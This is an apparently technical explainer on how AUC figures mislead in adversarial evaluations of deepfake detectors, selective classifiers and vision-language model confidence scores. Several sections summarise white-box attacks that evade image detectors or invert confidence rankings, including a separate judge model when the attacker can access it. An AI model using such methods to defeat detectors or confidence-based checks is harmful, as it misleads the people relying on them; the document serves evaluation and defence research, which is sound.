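Suppose a detector estimates the probability that an image is AI-generated and labels the image "fake" if that probability is at least 0.5. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen label. In the example below, the detector classifies two fakes and two real photographs, then classifies the fakes again after an attack.

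| Image | Truth | Probability of "fake" | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fake | 0.95 | Right | 0.95 |
| B | Fake | 0.80 | Right | 0.80 |
| C | Real | 0.10 | Right | 0.90 |
| D | Real | 0.65 | Wrong | 0.65 |
| E (A after the attack) | Fake | 0.30 | Wrong | 0.70 |
| F (B after the attack) | Fake | 0.08 | Wrong | 0.92 |

An evaluator can compute three different AUCs from these rows:

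| | Positives | Negatives | Score | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class AUC | Fake: A, B, E, F | Real: C, D | Probability of "fake" | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| Correctness AUC | Right: A, B, C | Wrong: D, E, F | Confidence | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |
| Detection AUC | Attacked: E, F | Unaltered: A, B, C, D | 1 − confidence | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |

Class AUC measures how well the detector ranks fakes above real photographs. Correctness AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and detection AUC measures how well low confidence distinguishes attacked inputs from clean ones. If a paper reports only "AUC under attack", the term could refer to any of the three, but for a detector it usually refers to class AUC.

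### Missing every fake with an AUC of 1

In this example, there are five fakes and five real photographs, and the attacker alters only the fakes. The real photographs keep their scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and the threshold stays at 0.5.

| Attack | Scores of the five fakes | Fakes caught | Class AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 5 | 1 |
| Stops just below the threshold | 0.45, 0.46, 0.47, 0.48, 0.49 | 0 | 1 |
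| Stops among the real photographs | 0.07, 0.12, 0.17, 0.22, 0.27 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Continues past the real photographs | 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

All three attacks change the detector's answers equally often, leaving accuracy over the ten images at 50%. The AUC depends on how far an attack continues after the answer has changed. Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0 stops at the decision boundary, so it tends to leave a high AUC. PGD usually runs for a fixed number of steps and can push the scores much lower. An evaluator who compared the two by AUC might wrongly conclude that PGD fooled the detector more often.

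The detector's error rates do put limits on the AUC. Let a be the true positive rate at the threshold in use and b the false positive rate, and draw one positive and one negative at random:

- With probability a(1 − b), only the positive reaches the threshold, so it must have the higher score.
- With probability b(1 − a), only the negative reaches the threshold, so the positive must have the lower score.
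- Otherwise both are on the same side of the threshold, and either could have the higher score.

The AUC is the probability that the positive scores higher, so

a(1 − b) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − b(1 − a)

| Detector | a | b | Lowest possible AUC | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, no attack | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| Misses half the fakes | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Misses every fake | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
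| Misses every fake and flags every real photograph | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, makes the same point with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.25, which bound the AUC between 0.60 and 0.95.

A two-class detector that gets everything wrong must have an AUC of 0, as the last row of the table shows. The AUC of such a two-class detector can therefore stay high when accuracy collapses only if the detector still classifies one class fairly well, typically because the attacker did not alter that class's inputs.

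In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021) trained small networks to recognise adversarial images from the activity inside a classifier, and tested them on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. One detector, trained on FGSM images and tested on a weak PGD attack, had an AUC of 0.999 but an accuracy of 50.4%. It scored nearly every image below the 0.5 threshold, so it called nearly all of them clean. But about 99% of the clean images scored below 0.001, and over 99% of the attacked images scored above it. Moving the threshold to 0.001 would have raised accuracy to over 99%.

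Another detector from Sterneck and colleagues had an AUC of 0 and an accuracy of 37.7%. It flagged about three quarters of the attacked images and nearly all the clean ones, and it gave every clean image a higher score than any attacked image. It therefore separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong direction, although Sterneck and colleagues describe an AUC of 0 as "entirely inaccurate".

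### Ties from saturated scores

Saturation affects the AUC because it makes different scores equal. Suppose rounding turns every score into exactly 0 or 1. Two cases on the same side of the threshold then tie, and each tie counts as one half:

AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = (1 + a − b) / 2

In this case, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of positives and negatives that the detector gets right. This value is exactly halfway between the two bounds on the AUC. The AUC therefore adds no information beyond the error rates at the threshold.

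In the ten-image example, rounding would set all ten scores to 0 after any of the three attacks, so the evaluator would get an AUC of 0.5 whether the true ranking was perfect or completely reversed.

Floating-point arithmetic can produce this error even if only one of the two probabilities rounds. Suppose the "fake" logit is 20 below the "real" logit for every real photograph and 30 below it for every attacked fake. The probabilities of "fake" are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, which a 32-bit float can represent, so the AUC is 0. But the probability of "real" rounds to 1 for every image, because both gaps exceed 16.6. An evaluator who computes the score as 1 minus the probability of "real" gets 0 for every image and an AUC of 0.5. In bfloat16, gaps above 5.5 are enough to cause this. A service that returns probabilities to two decimal places causes the same problem at even smaller gaps.

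With two classes, the remedy is to use the difference between the logits, as with TextFooler's word ranking. With more classes, the equivalent is the class's own logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits.

In two sets of tests by Sterneck and colleagues, detectors trained on the strongest attacks had an AUC of exactly 0.500 in eleven of the twelve tests on weaker ones. With 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images, random scores would typically give an AUC about 0.004 away from 0.5. Eleven values of exactly 0.500 therefore suggest that these detectors gave almost every image the same score. Sterneck and colleagues don't explain the result, and saturation is only one possible cause.

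### Ten classes, no correct answers and an AUC of 0.89

With more than two classes, a classifier can have a high AUC and an accuracy of zero. Evaluators commonly compute a one-versus-rest AUC for each class and average the results. For each AUC, the positives are that class's images, the negatives are all other images, and the score is the probability of the class.

Suppose a test set has 90 images, nine from each of ten classes. After an attack, the classifier gives each image's true class a probability of 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The wrong class is different for each of the nine images in a class. The true class always ranks second, so accuracy is 0.

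For each class, the nine positives all score 0.45. Of the 81 negatives, nine score 0.55 because the classifier misclassifies them as this class, and the other 72 score 0. Each positive therefore outranks 72 of the 81 negatives, so the AUC is 72 / 81 = 8/9, or about 0.89. The mean over all ten classes is also 8/9.

The ten AUCs are equal because the mistakes are spread evenly, but their mean doesn't depend on that spread. If the classifier mistook every panda for a bear and every other image for a panda, the AUC would be 0 for "panda", 8/9 for "bear" and 1 for each of the remaining eight classes, so the mean would still be 8/9.

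For K classes of equal size, the same pattern gives a mean AUC of (K − 2) / (K − 1), which is 0 for two classes, 0.5 for three and 0.99 for a hundred. With more classes, a single wrong class overtaking the true one lowers the mean AUC less, because most of the comparisons involve images that the classifier never confuses with the class being scored.

An attack that stops at the decision boundary tends to produce this pattern because it leaves the true class's probability just below that of the predicted class. If the attack continues until the wrong class has a probability of 1 and all the others have 0, the positives tie with 72 negatives and score below nine. The mean AUC is then 4/9, or 0.44, although accuracy was already 0 at the boundary.

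The AUC of 8/9 correctly describes the ranking, in which the right answer is always among the classifier's top two. But it doesn't measure robust accuracy, which is 0.

### Image detectors under attack

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), Carlini and Farid attacked a detector of AI-generated images whose original AUC was 0.95, or between 0.966 and 0.99 in the individual experiments. Five different attacks, mostly on the fakes alone, reduced the AUC to 0.27, 0.22, 0.17, 0.085 and 0.0005.

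An AUC this low does imply that the detector fails in use. Rearranging the bounds shows that a detector with false positive rate b catches at most AUC / (1 − b) of the fakes, and at least 1 − (1 − AUC) / b of them. For a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real photographs, the limits are:

| AUC | Share of fakes caught |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% to 100% |
| 0.27 | at most 28% |
| 0.22 | at most 23% |
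| 0.17 | at most 18% |
| 0.085 | at most 9% |
| 0.0005 | at most 0.05% |

A classifier with an AUC of 0.95 can still miss every fake at this threshold, because all the fakes could score just below the highest 5% of real photographs. If the AUC is near 0, the classifier misses nearly every fake at any threshold that passes most real photographs.

Newer detectors do no better. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) ran white-box PGD against seven detectors, changing pixel values by up to 16 levels out of 255. The AUC fell to 0.00 for five of them and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. They altered the real photographs as well as the fakes, which makes an AUC of 0 easier to reach because the two groups' scores move towards and then past each other. Someone might attack real photographs to discredit them, but that is a different threat from passing off fakes as real, and AUCs from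 tests that alter both groups aren't comparable with those from tests that alter only the fakes.

Eddoubi and colleagues also attacked each detector with images built using the other six. The AUCs ranged from 0.02 to 0.36, so even an attacker without access to a detector could reverse its ranking.

They report AUC under attack because accuracy depends on a threshold that nobody had adjusted to their images. Their results on unaltered images support this concern. (The published headings for accuracy and F1, another summary of a classifier's errors, must be swapped. One row gives an accuracy of 0.02 and an F1 of 0.21, but F1 can't exceed 0.04 at that accuracy. The figures below correct for this.)

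| Detector | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, as released | 21% | 0.46 |
| Ojha and colleagues, as released | 33% | 0.68 |
| Cavia and colleagues, retrained | 55% | 0.84 |
| Chen and colleagues, CLIP version | 81% | 0.73 |
| Wang and colleagues, retrained | 99% | 0.99 |

Four fifths of the images were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would be 80% accurate. The detector with 81% accuracy barely beats that, while the one with 55% accuracy ranks the images considerably better and mainly needs a different threshold.

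The "attack success rate" that Eddoubi and colleagues report is confusing because it measures the percentage by which the AUC falls, not how many answers the attack changes. A fall from 0.99 to 0.5, which leaves the ranking no better than chance, counts as a success rate of only 49%. Equal rates can also describe different outcomes. At a limit of 32 levels, the detectors AIDE and DDD both have a rate of 35.1%, but AIDE's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.50 and DDD's from 0.89 to 0.57.

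Eddoubi and colleagues tested two commercial detectors on 50 real photographs and 50 fakes, and reported accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. The attack cut the share of fakes that Sightengine caught from 66% to 0%, and HIVE's from 60% to 44%. Neither service flagged any real photographs. Because Sightengine caught no fakes and flagged no real photographs at this threshold, its AUC could be anything from 0 to 1. HIVE's could be anything from 0.44 to 1. The accuracies show the failure clearly, but not whether a different threshold would help.

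*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, August 2026) tests three detectors that have no trained classifier. They use an image generator's autoencoder, which compresses an image and restores it. A small difference between the original and the restored image suggests that the generator made the image. The attack alters fakes so that the autoencoder restores them badly. Changes of 3 or 4 levels out of 255 generally lowered the AUC to 0.5 or below.

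Demchenko and colleagues reasonably call detection unreliable at that point, but scores with an AUC of 0.5 can still be useful. If an attack moved half of the fakes below every real photograph and left the other half above, the AUC would be 0.5, yet the detector could still catch half of the fakes with no false alarms. If the attack mixed all the fakes in among the real photographs, the AUC could also be 0.5, but no threshold would work.

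### Can reversing the output rescue the detector?

Reversing a detector's scores turns any AUC into 1 minus that AUC, so an AUC of 0 becomes 1. This suggests a simple defence, since the attack seems to have kept the information in the scores and only reversed their order.

Reversing a detector's scores fails on clean inputs. Wang and colleagues' retrained detector had an AUC of 0.99 on unaltered images and 0.00 under white-box attack. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC to 1.00 on the attacked images but lower it to 0.01 on the unaltered ones, so an attacker could get past the reversed detector by submitting an ordinary fake.

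If the attacker alters only some of the fakes, the AUC is a weighted average of the clean and attacked values. With Carlini and Farid's values of 0.95 and 0.0005, reversing the scores improves the ranking only if the attacker has altered more than 47% of the fakes. With their 0.22 in place of 0.0005, the share must exceed 62%. Near these shares, the detector does little better than chance whether or not the scores are reversed.

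Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, studied a more selective reversal in a simple mathematical model. They reversed only the decisions close to the threshold, where they expected most adversarial inputs. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs from 93% to 79%, because most decisions near the threshold had been right. With a detector for the handwritten digit 1, the same kind of reversal raised the false positive rate on ordinary images almost tenfold.

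Reversal has a better chance against a fixed attack, one that the attacker keeps using without reacting to the defence. Echauz and colleagues proposed this procedure:

1. Collect recent inputs whose true class has become known.
2. Estimate how the scores of each class are now distributed.
3. Compute, for every score, which class is more likely.
4. Reverse the original decision only where the more likely class has changed.
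5. Restore the original rule when the attack ends.

The resulting rule may have several thresholds. For example, if ordinary fakes score above the real photographs and altered fakes score below them, the rule flags both high and low scores as fake. Simply reversing the scores would catch the altered fakes but miss the ordinary ones.

Echauz and colleagues tried the procedure on a malware detector, using altered files that it misclassified with high confidence. The attack had lowered the ROC curve to about chance level, and the new rule recovered much of the loss, but not all of it. They appear to have tested the rule on the same files they used to estimate the distributions, which would make it look better than it is.

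The procedure also needs correct labels during the attack. Echauz and colleagues say these labels can take from less than a second to several days to arrive. An unusual number of scores near the threshold can reveal an attack without labels, but their high-confidence files did not score near the threshold.

Even a fixed attack can have a different effect by the time an image reaches the detector. Eddoubi and colleagues compressed or shrank their attacked images before testing them again. For the retrained detector of Ojha and colleagues, whose AUC on unaltered images was about 0.91, their figures imply these values at a limit of 16 levels:

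| Processing after the attack | AUC | AUC after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shrinking to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarging again | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The defender would have to know how someone had processed each image before deciding whether to reverse its score.

An adaptive attacker can defeat both kinds of reversal. If the defender has reversed every score, the attacker submits unaltered fakes. Keeping the direction secret wouldn't help for long, since the attacker could discover it with a few test images.

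A rule that flags both ends of the scale is slightly harder to defeat. Suppose an attack moves a fake's score from 0.9 to 0.01 by adding a pattern of changes to the image. A neural network's output is normally a continuous function of its input, so if the attacker adds the pattern gradually, the score passes through every value in between, including those typical of real photographs. The attacker can stop at any of these values, having changed the image less than the full attack would.

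The attacker can give the fakes the same distribution of scores as real photographs by stopping the attack on each fake at a score drawn at random from those of the real photographs. The AUC is then 0.5, and no rule based on the score alone, including a threshold or a reversal, can separate the two groups. An AUC near 0 under a fixed attack shows that the attacker can move the scores further than this requires, so it is not evidence of recoverable robustness.

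The defender could still use a second signal. RDD, one of the three detectors that Demchenko and colleagues tested, has an optional score based on the generator's denoising network. This score detected fakes better as the attack grew stronger, because the changes made the images less like the generator's normal output. But neither attack was designed to control this score, and an attacker who knew about it could include it in the loss.

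Carlini and Farid discuss whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Reversing a detector helps a defender who moves after the attacker has finished, but a deployed detector usually faces attackers who can study it. Eddoubi and colleagues' benchmark consists of finished images, so a reversed detector could do very well on the attacked ones. They recommend also reporting results on the clean images, which would reveal the reversal.

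### What to report with the AUC

The most useful additions are the true and false positive rates at a threshold fixed before the attack. They show how many fakes get through and how many real photographs the detector wrongly flags. An attack that moves the scores without changing any answers can't improve these rates. Overall accuracy is less informative because it depends on the mix of classes, as the detector with 81% accuracy showed.

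If a detector has no established threshold, an evaluator can take a separate set of unaltered real photographs, find the score that only 5% of them exceed, and count how many attacked fakes exceed it. This would work for the detectors of Demchenko and colleagues and for those in RAID. If the attacker alters real photographs too, the evaluator has to measure the false positive rate again on the altered ones.

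Several other details affect how a reader should interpret an AUC:

- **Clean AUC.** A value of 0.5 means something different for a detector that started at 0.99 than for one that started at 0.55.
- **The classes under attack.** Altering both groups can lower the AUC much more than altering the fakes alone.
- **The direction of the score.** An evaluator who reports whichever is larger, the AUC or 1 minus the AUC, turns a complete reversal into a perfect result.
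- **The share of tied pairs.** Many ties suggest that saturation or rounding has pulled the AUC towards 0.5.
- **Accuracy, for more than two classes.** A mean AUC of 0.89 is compatible with no correct answers at all.

The number of images also matters, particularly for strict thresholds. Demchenko and colleagues used 100 real photographs, so a threshold that flags 5% of them would depend on just five images.

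## Confidence as a guide to which answers are correct

Correctness AUC is useful when a system can decline to use an answer. A hospital might let a classifier handle the scans it is confident about and refer the rest to a doctor. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) describes such a system, which computes a confidence for each prediction and accepts the prediction if the confidence reaches a threshold. This works if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, which is what correctness AUC measures.

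Correctness AUC contains no information about how many answers are right. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate this with two imaginary classifiers that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Correctness AUC |
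|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| B | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

An investor who follows B only when its confidence is 0.6 never makes a mistake, but has to ignore 60% of its predictions. Each of A's predictions has a 5% chance of being wrong, and A's confidence doesn't help the investor avoid the wrong ones.

Changing the temperature can change correctness AUC when there are more than two classes. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that it can't, because any ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but temperature is guaranteed to preserve that order only with two classes. Suppose one image's top logit leads a single rival by 2, and another's leads two rivals by 2.5 each. At a temperature of 1 the confidences are 0.88 and 0.86, but at 0.5 they are 0.982 and 0.987, which reverses the order. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Galil and colleagues found that choosing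 the temperature by calibration consistently raised correctness AUC.

Saturation lowers correctness AUC by creating ties between confidences. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues noticed this when they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space (*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, 2022). For a vision transformer with 98.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic, 0.86 in 32-bit and 0.69 in 16-bit. Rounding affected 82% of the confidences even at 32 bits. They recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers, or dividing them by a temperature, before computing softmax.

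### Too few right answers

Correctness AUC is undefined at an accuracy of zero because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. Jaeger and colleagues' formula divides by both the number of right answers and the number of wrong ones, so it is also undefined at 100%.

Just above zero the AUC exists but depends heavily on chance. If confidence carries no information and there are no ties, its standard error around 0.5 is

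√( (r + w + 1) / (12 · r · w) )

where r is the number of right answers and w the number of wrong ones. The formula comes from the Mann–Whitney U test, a standard test of whether one group tends to score higher than another. For 1,000 test inputs it gives:

| Right answers | Standard error | Range that contains 95% of results |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.042 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
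| 5 | 0.13 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| 0 | undefined | – |

With five correct answers, moving one from the lowest confidence to the highest raises the AUC by 0.2. A successful attack leaves few correct answers, which makes correctness AUC harder to measure, so a value of 0.7 after such an attack may be due to chance.

### Why the AUCs of two models aren't comparable

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that correctness AUC can assess a single model but can't be used to compare models. The labels in this test are "right" and "wrong", and each model makes its own errors, so each model faces a different test. In this small example, two classifiers give the same six images the same confidences:

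| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Correctness AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | 0.4 |
| Classifier Q | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |

Q makes all of P's mistakes and three more, yet its AUC is much higher. Ding and colleagues made the same criticism in 2019 with a partly artificial experiment. They changed a real model's least confident correct answers to incorrect ones without changing the confidences, and the AUC rose.

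Galil and colleagues reply that a model's confidence would normally change if its prediction did. They also point out that a classifier like Q has an advantage, because its user can tell which answers to trust. In real models, a high AUC doesn't seem to come from low accuracy. Across 523 ImageNet classifiers, the rank correlation between correctness AUC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUC had the fourth-highest accuracy.

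This defends the measure well on ordinary images, but less well under attack. An attack that stops at the decision boundary does roughly what Ding and colleagues did by hand. Low-confidence answers are usually the easiest to change, and they still have low confidence after the attack changes them.

Attacks can also make models harder to compare. Ashukha and colleagues accept comparisons when every model gets the same inputs and labels, as when each has to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They warn that this condition may not hold for adversarial inputs, because an attack generally produces different images for each model. If two defences have different correctness AUCs under white-box attack, the difference may come from their confidences, their errors or the images they received.

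### Combining accuracy and ranking

A developer can reduce undetected errors by making the classifier more accurate or by making its confidence a better warning. Jaeger and colleagues want one score that reflects both, and propose the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. To compute AURC, an evaluator sorts the N predictions from most to least confident and finds the error rate Rₖ among the first k, for every k from 1 to N:

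AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

A lower AURC is better. If several predictions have the same confidence, *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages the risk over all their possible orders. Otherwise, the AURC of a saturated classifier would depend on the order of the images in the test file.

A comparison by Jaeger and colleagues shows how AURC accounts for the classifier's accuracy, which correctness AUC leaves out. ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to estimate confidence, had a higher published correctness AUC than a method that averages repeated predictions with some units randomly switched off. But the averaging method also made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100 its AURC was 0.067, compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet, so it let through fewer errors on average.

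*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. Among 1,000 predictions, an error in the most confident one adds about 0.0075 to AURC, and an error in the 500th most confident adds about 0.0007. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a method with lower accuracy and a lower correctness AUC scored better on AURC because its competitor had a few very confident errors. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

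Their alternative, AUGRC, counts the accepted errors as a share of all inputs instead of accepted inputs. With a for accuracy and AUC for correctness AUC, it equals

AUGRC = (1 − AUC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

The first term measures bad ranking, and the second is the unavoidable cost of the errors even if the ranking is perfect. Both AURC and AUGRC remain defined when every answer is wrong:

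| Classifier | Accuracy | Correctness AUC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Always wrong | 0% | undefined | 1 | 0.5 |

(Galil and colleagues give B an AURC of 0.12, but the formula gives 0.23.)

The main objection is that such measures mix accuracy with the usefulness of confidence. A scores better than B on both measures, although only B's confidence is useful. Bernhardt and colleagues avoid risk–coverage curves for this reason, since an ensemble may get a better curve than a single network only because it makes fewer errors. Galil and colleagues give a real example from ImageNet. EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and AURC than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM, but no threshold raises the accuracy of its accepted answers above 95%. The transformer exceeds 95% at every coverage below one half.

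Subtracting the best AURC possible at a model's accuracy doesn't separate ranking ability from accuracy either. Galil and colleagues apply this correction to two classifiers, one with 20% accuracy and the other with 80%. Each gives all its answers the same confidence, so neither can rank them, yet the classifiers score 0.318 and 0.178 respectively. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) compares AURC values only within one combination of model and dataset, because AURC depends on the error rate.

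An evaluator can avoid most of this dispute by reporting accuracy and correctness AUC side by side. Readers can then calculate AUGRC from the formula and see which of the two has changed. If the system has a fixed threshold, the share of answers it accepts and the error rate among them are even more useful.

### A perfect AUC from a failed attack

Saturation can cause an attack to fail, which can make correctness AUC look excellent. The following example is an inference from the arithmetic, not a published result.

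A two-class classifier labels 1,000 images correctly. On 200 of them, the logit gap is so large that the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero, so an attack that uses this gradient returns the images unchanged, with a confidence of 1. On the other 800, the attack succeeds and stops just past the decision boundary, at a confidence of 0.51. The evaluator then repeats the attack with the logit difference as the loss, and it succeeds on every image.

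| | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 200, at confidence 1 | None |
| Wrong answers | 800, at confidence 0.51 | 1,000, at confidence 0.51 |
| Measured robust accuracy | 20% | 0% |
| Correctness AUC | 1 | undefined |
| AURC | 0.48 | 1 |
| AUGRC | 0.32 | 0.5 |

The perfect AUC in the cross-entropy column shows only that confidence separates images with a usable gradient from images without one. An evaluator who saw only the cross-entropy results might recommend confidence as a safeguard, because rejecting everything below 0.9 leaves only correct answers. AURC and AUGRC are also too favourable in that column, though they do get worse when the attack improves.

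If the attack on cross-entropy continued until the 800 wrong answers had confidences that rounded to 1, all 1,000 answers would tie and the AUC would be 0.5, but the robust accuracy of 20% would be just as wrong as before.

### The same answers with reversed confidence

Conversely, an attack can leave every answer unchanged but reverse the ranking. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) demonstrated this on ImageNet in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, and believed they were the first to do so for any method of estimating uncertainty. They reported AURC instead of correctness AUC. The table gives their results for an attacker with full access to the network, who could change each colour value by little more than one level out of 255. The last column is the AURC that would result if every wrong answer had higher confidence than every right one.

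| Network | Accuracy, before and after | AURC before | AURC after | Worst possible AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 0.070 | 0.555 | 0.582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 0.069 | 0.553 | 0.558 |

The reversal was therefore almost complete. If a user had kept only the 20% of EfficientNetB0's answers with the highest confidence, almost all of them would have been wrong. This damage doesn't affect robust accuracy, because no answer changed.

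Attackers without access to the network did less harm, but still a lot. With a limit ten times as large, they raised AURC to 0.457 for ResNet50 and 0.301 for EfficientNetB0. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested SelectiveNet, which is trained to reject doubtful inputs. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised one version's error rate on accepted answers from 0.67% to 8.29%. Its error rate over all answers was 6.46%, so under attack, accepting every answer would have given a lower error rate.

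Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attack*, measured calibration instead of ranking. On CIFAR-100, they raised the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 0.052 to 0.606 while its accuracy stayed at 88%.

### Four vision-language models

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) extended the test to models that answer questions about an image in words. They required every character of the answer to stay the same and allowed pixel values to change by up to 8 levels out of 255. For each combination of four models and three question sets, they used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. They tested seven confidence scores, including the probability of the answer's words and the output of small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input.

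The table shows the range of correctness AUCs over the three question sets. The clean values are medians over the seven scores, as are the values for an attacker who knows which answers are right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested an attacker without this knowledge on only two of the scores.

| Model | Clean images | Attacker knows which answers are right | Attacker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
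| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.72–0.80 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.29–0.39 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.78–0.80 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.29–0.37 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.75–0.83 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.30–0.35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.73–0.77 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.36–0.44 |

The attacker here knows the right answers, which a real one often would not. A real attacker would then have to use the model's original confidence as an imperfect guide to which answers are right. Exactly reversing a ranking with an AUC of 0.78 gives an AUC of 0.22, not 0. Even so, every value in the last column is below 0.5, so a system that relied on these scores would tend to rank wrong answers above right ones.

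To see where the ranking fails, Khanmohammadi and colleagues split the pairs of right and wrong answers into two kinds. In a same-answer pair, the model gave the same answer to both questions, such as "yes", and was right only once. The wording can't help to tell the two apart, so the score has to do it alone. In a different-answer pair, a score can also benefit if one answer is right more often than the other. Since AUC is an average over pairs, it splits exactly:

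AUC = w · AUC_same + (1 − w) · AUC_different

Here w is the share of pairs that share an answer. The values below assume that the score takes the answer into account and that the attacker knows which answers are right. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so about half of its pairs share an answer. GQA has more varied answers.

| Model and question set | w | AUC, same answer | AUC, different answers | AUC, all pairs |
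|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, POPE | 0.498 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Gemma, POPE | 0.465 | 0.044 | 0.295 | 0.178 |
| Molmo, GQA | 0.066 | 0.450 | 0.279 | 0.291 |
| Molmo, POPE | 0.525 | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.520 |

The AUC stayed above 0.5 in only one of the 84 combinations of score, model and question set. That combination was for Molmo on POPE, and its margin of error includes 0.5. The attack was less able to mix up Molmo's same-answer pairs. This hardly helped on GQA, because few pairs shared an answer.

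Khanmohammadi and colleagues also simulated a system that accepts only confident answers, with a threshold that let through 10% of the wrong answers on clean images. For InternVL on POPE, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2% under attack, whereas accepting every answer would have given 50%. Average AURC across all models and question sets rose from 0.30 to 0.80, close to 0.85, the worst possible value at 50% accuracy. After adjusting for each model's normal error rate, they found that in all twelve combinations of model and question set, an attack aimed at this system made it worse than accepting every answer.

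Adversarial training made the scores more informative under attack but less informative on clean images. For Gemma on POPE, the strongest training raised the attacked AUC from 0.061 to 0.385 and lowered the clean AUC from 0.865 to 0.629. Asking a separate model to judge the answers helped only when the attacker had no access to that model. Its average AUC was 0.655 on clean images, 0.571 when the attack targeted only the answering model, and 0.287 when the attacker had full access to both.

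The attack works only if the attacker has the model's gradients and controls the image, and the altered images don't work well against other models. Compressing the altered images as JPEGs reduced the range over which the attack could move the scores by between a quarter and two thirds. For longer answers, the two scores from small trained classifiers kept AUCs of 0.58 to 0.62 on InternVL and LLaVA but fell below 0.5 on Gemma and Molmo. Khanmohammadi and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They also didn't attack methods that estimate confidence by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the meanings of its answers.

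## Confidence as a sign that an input was attacked

Correctness AUC measures how well confidence identifies a classifier's mistakes. A defender might also use confidence to detect attacks, by rejecting any input on which the classifier is unsure. According to *AEGIS* (2026), a study of attack detection in vision sensors, early detectors did this on the assumption that adversarial changes lower confidence. Detection AUC measures how well this method works. It is 1 if every attacked input has lower confidence than every clean one, and 0 if every attacked input has higher confidence than every clean one.

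### When the attack stops

During a successful attack, confidence falls until the true class and a wrong class tie at the decision boundary, where neither can have a probability above 0.5. It then rises as the wrong class becomes more probable. Confidence is therefore low if the attack stops just past the boundary, but it can approach 1 if the attack continues.

Suppose a classifier labels four clean images correctly, with confidences of 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and an attack then fools it on all four. The detection AUC depends entirely on where the attack stops:

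| Probability of the wrong class when the attack stops | Attack success rate | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.93 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 100% | 0 |

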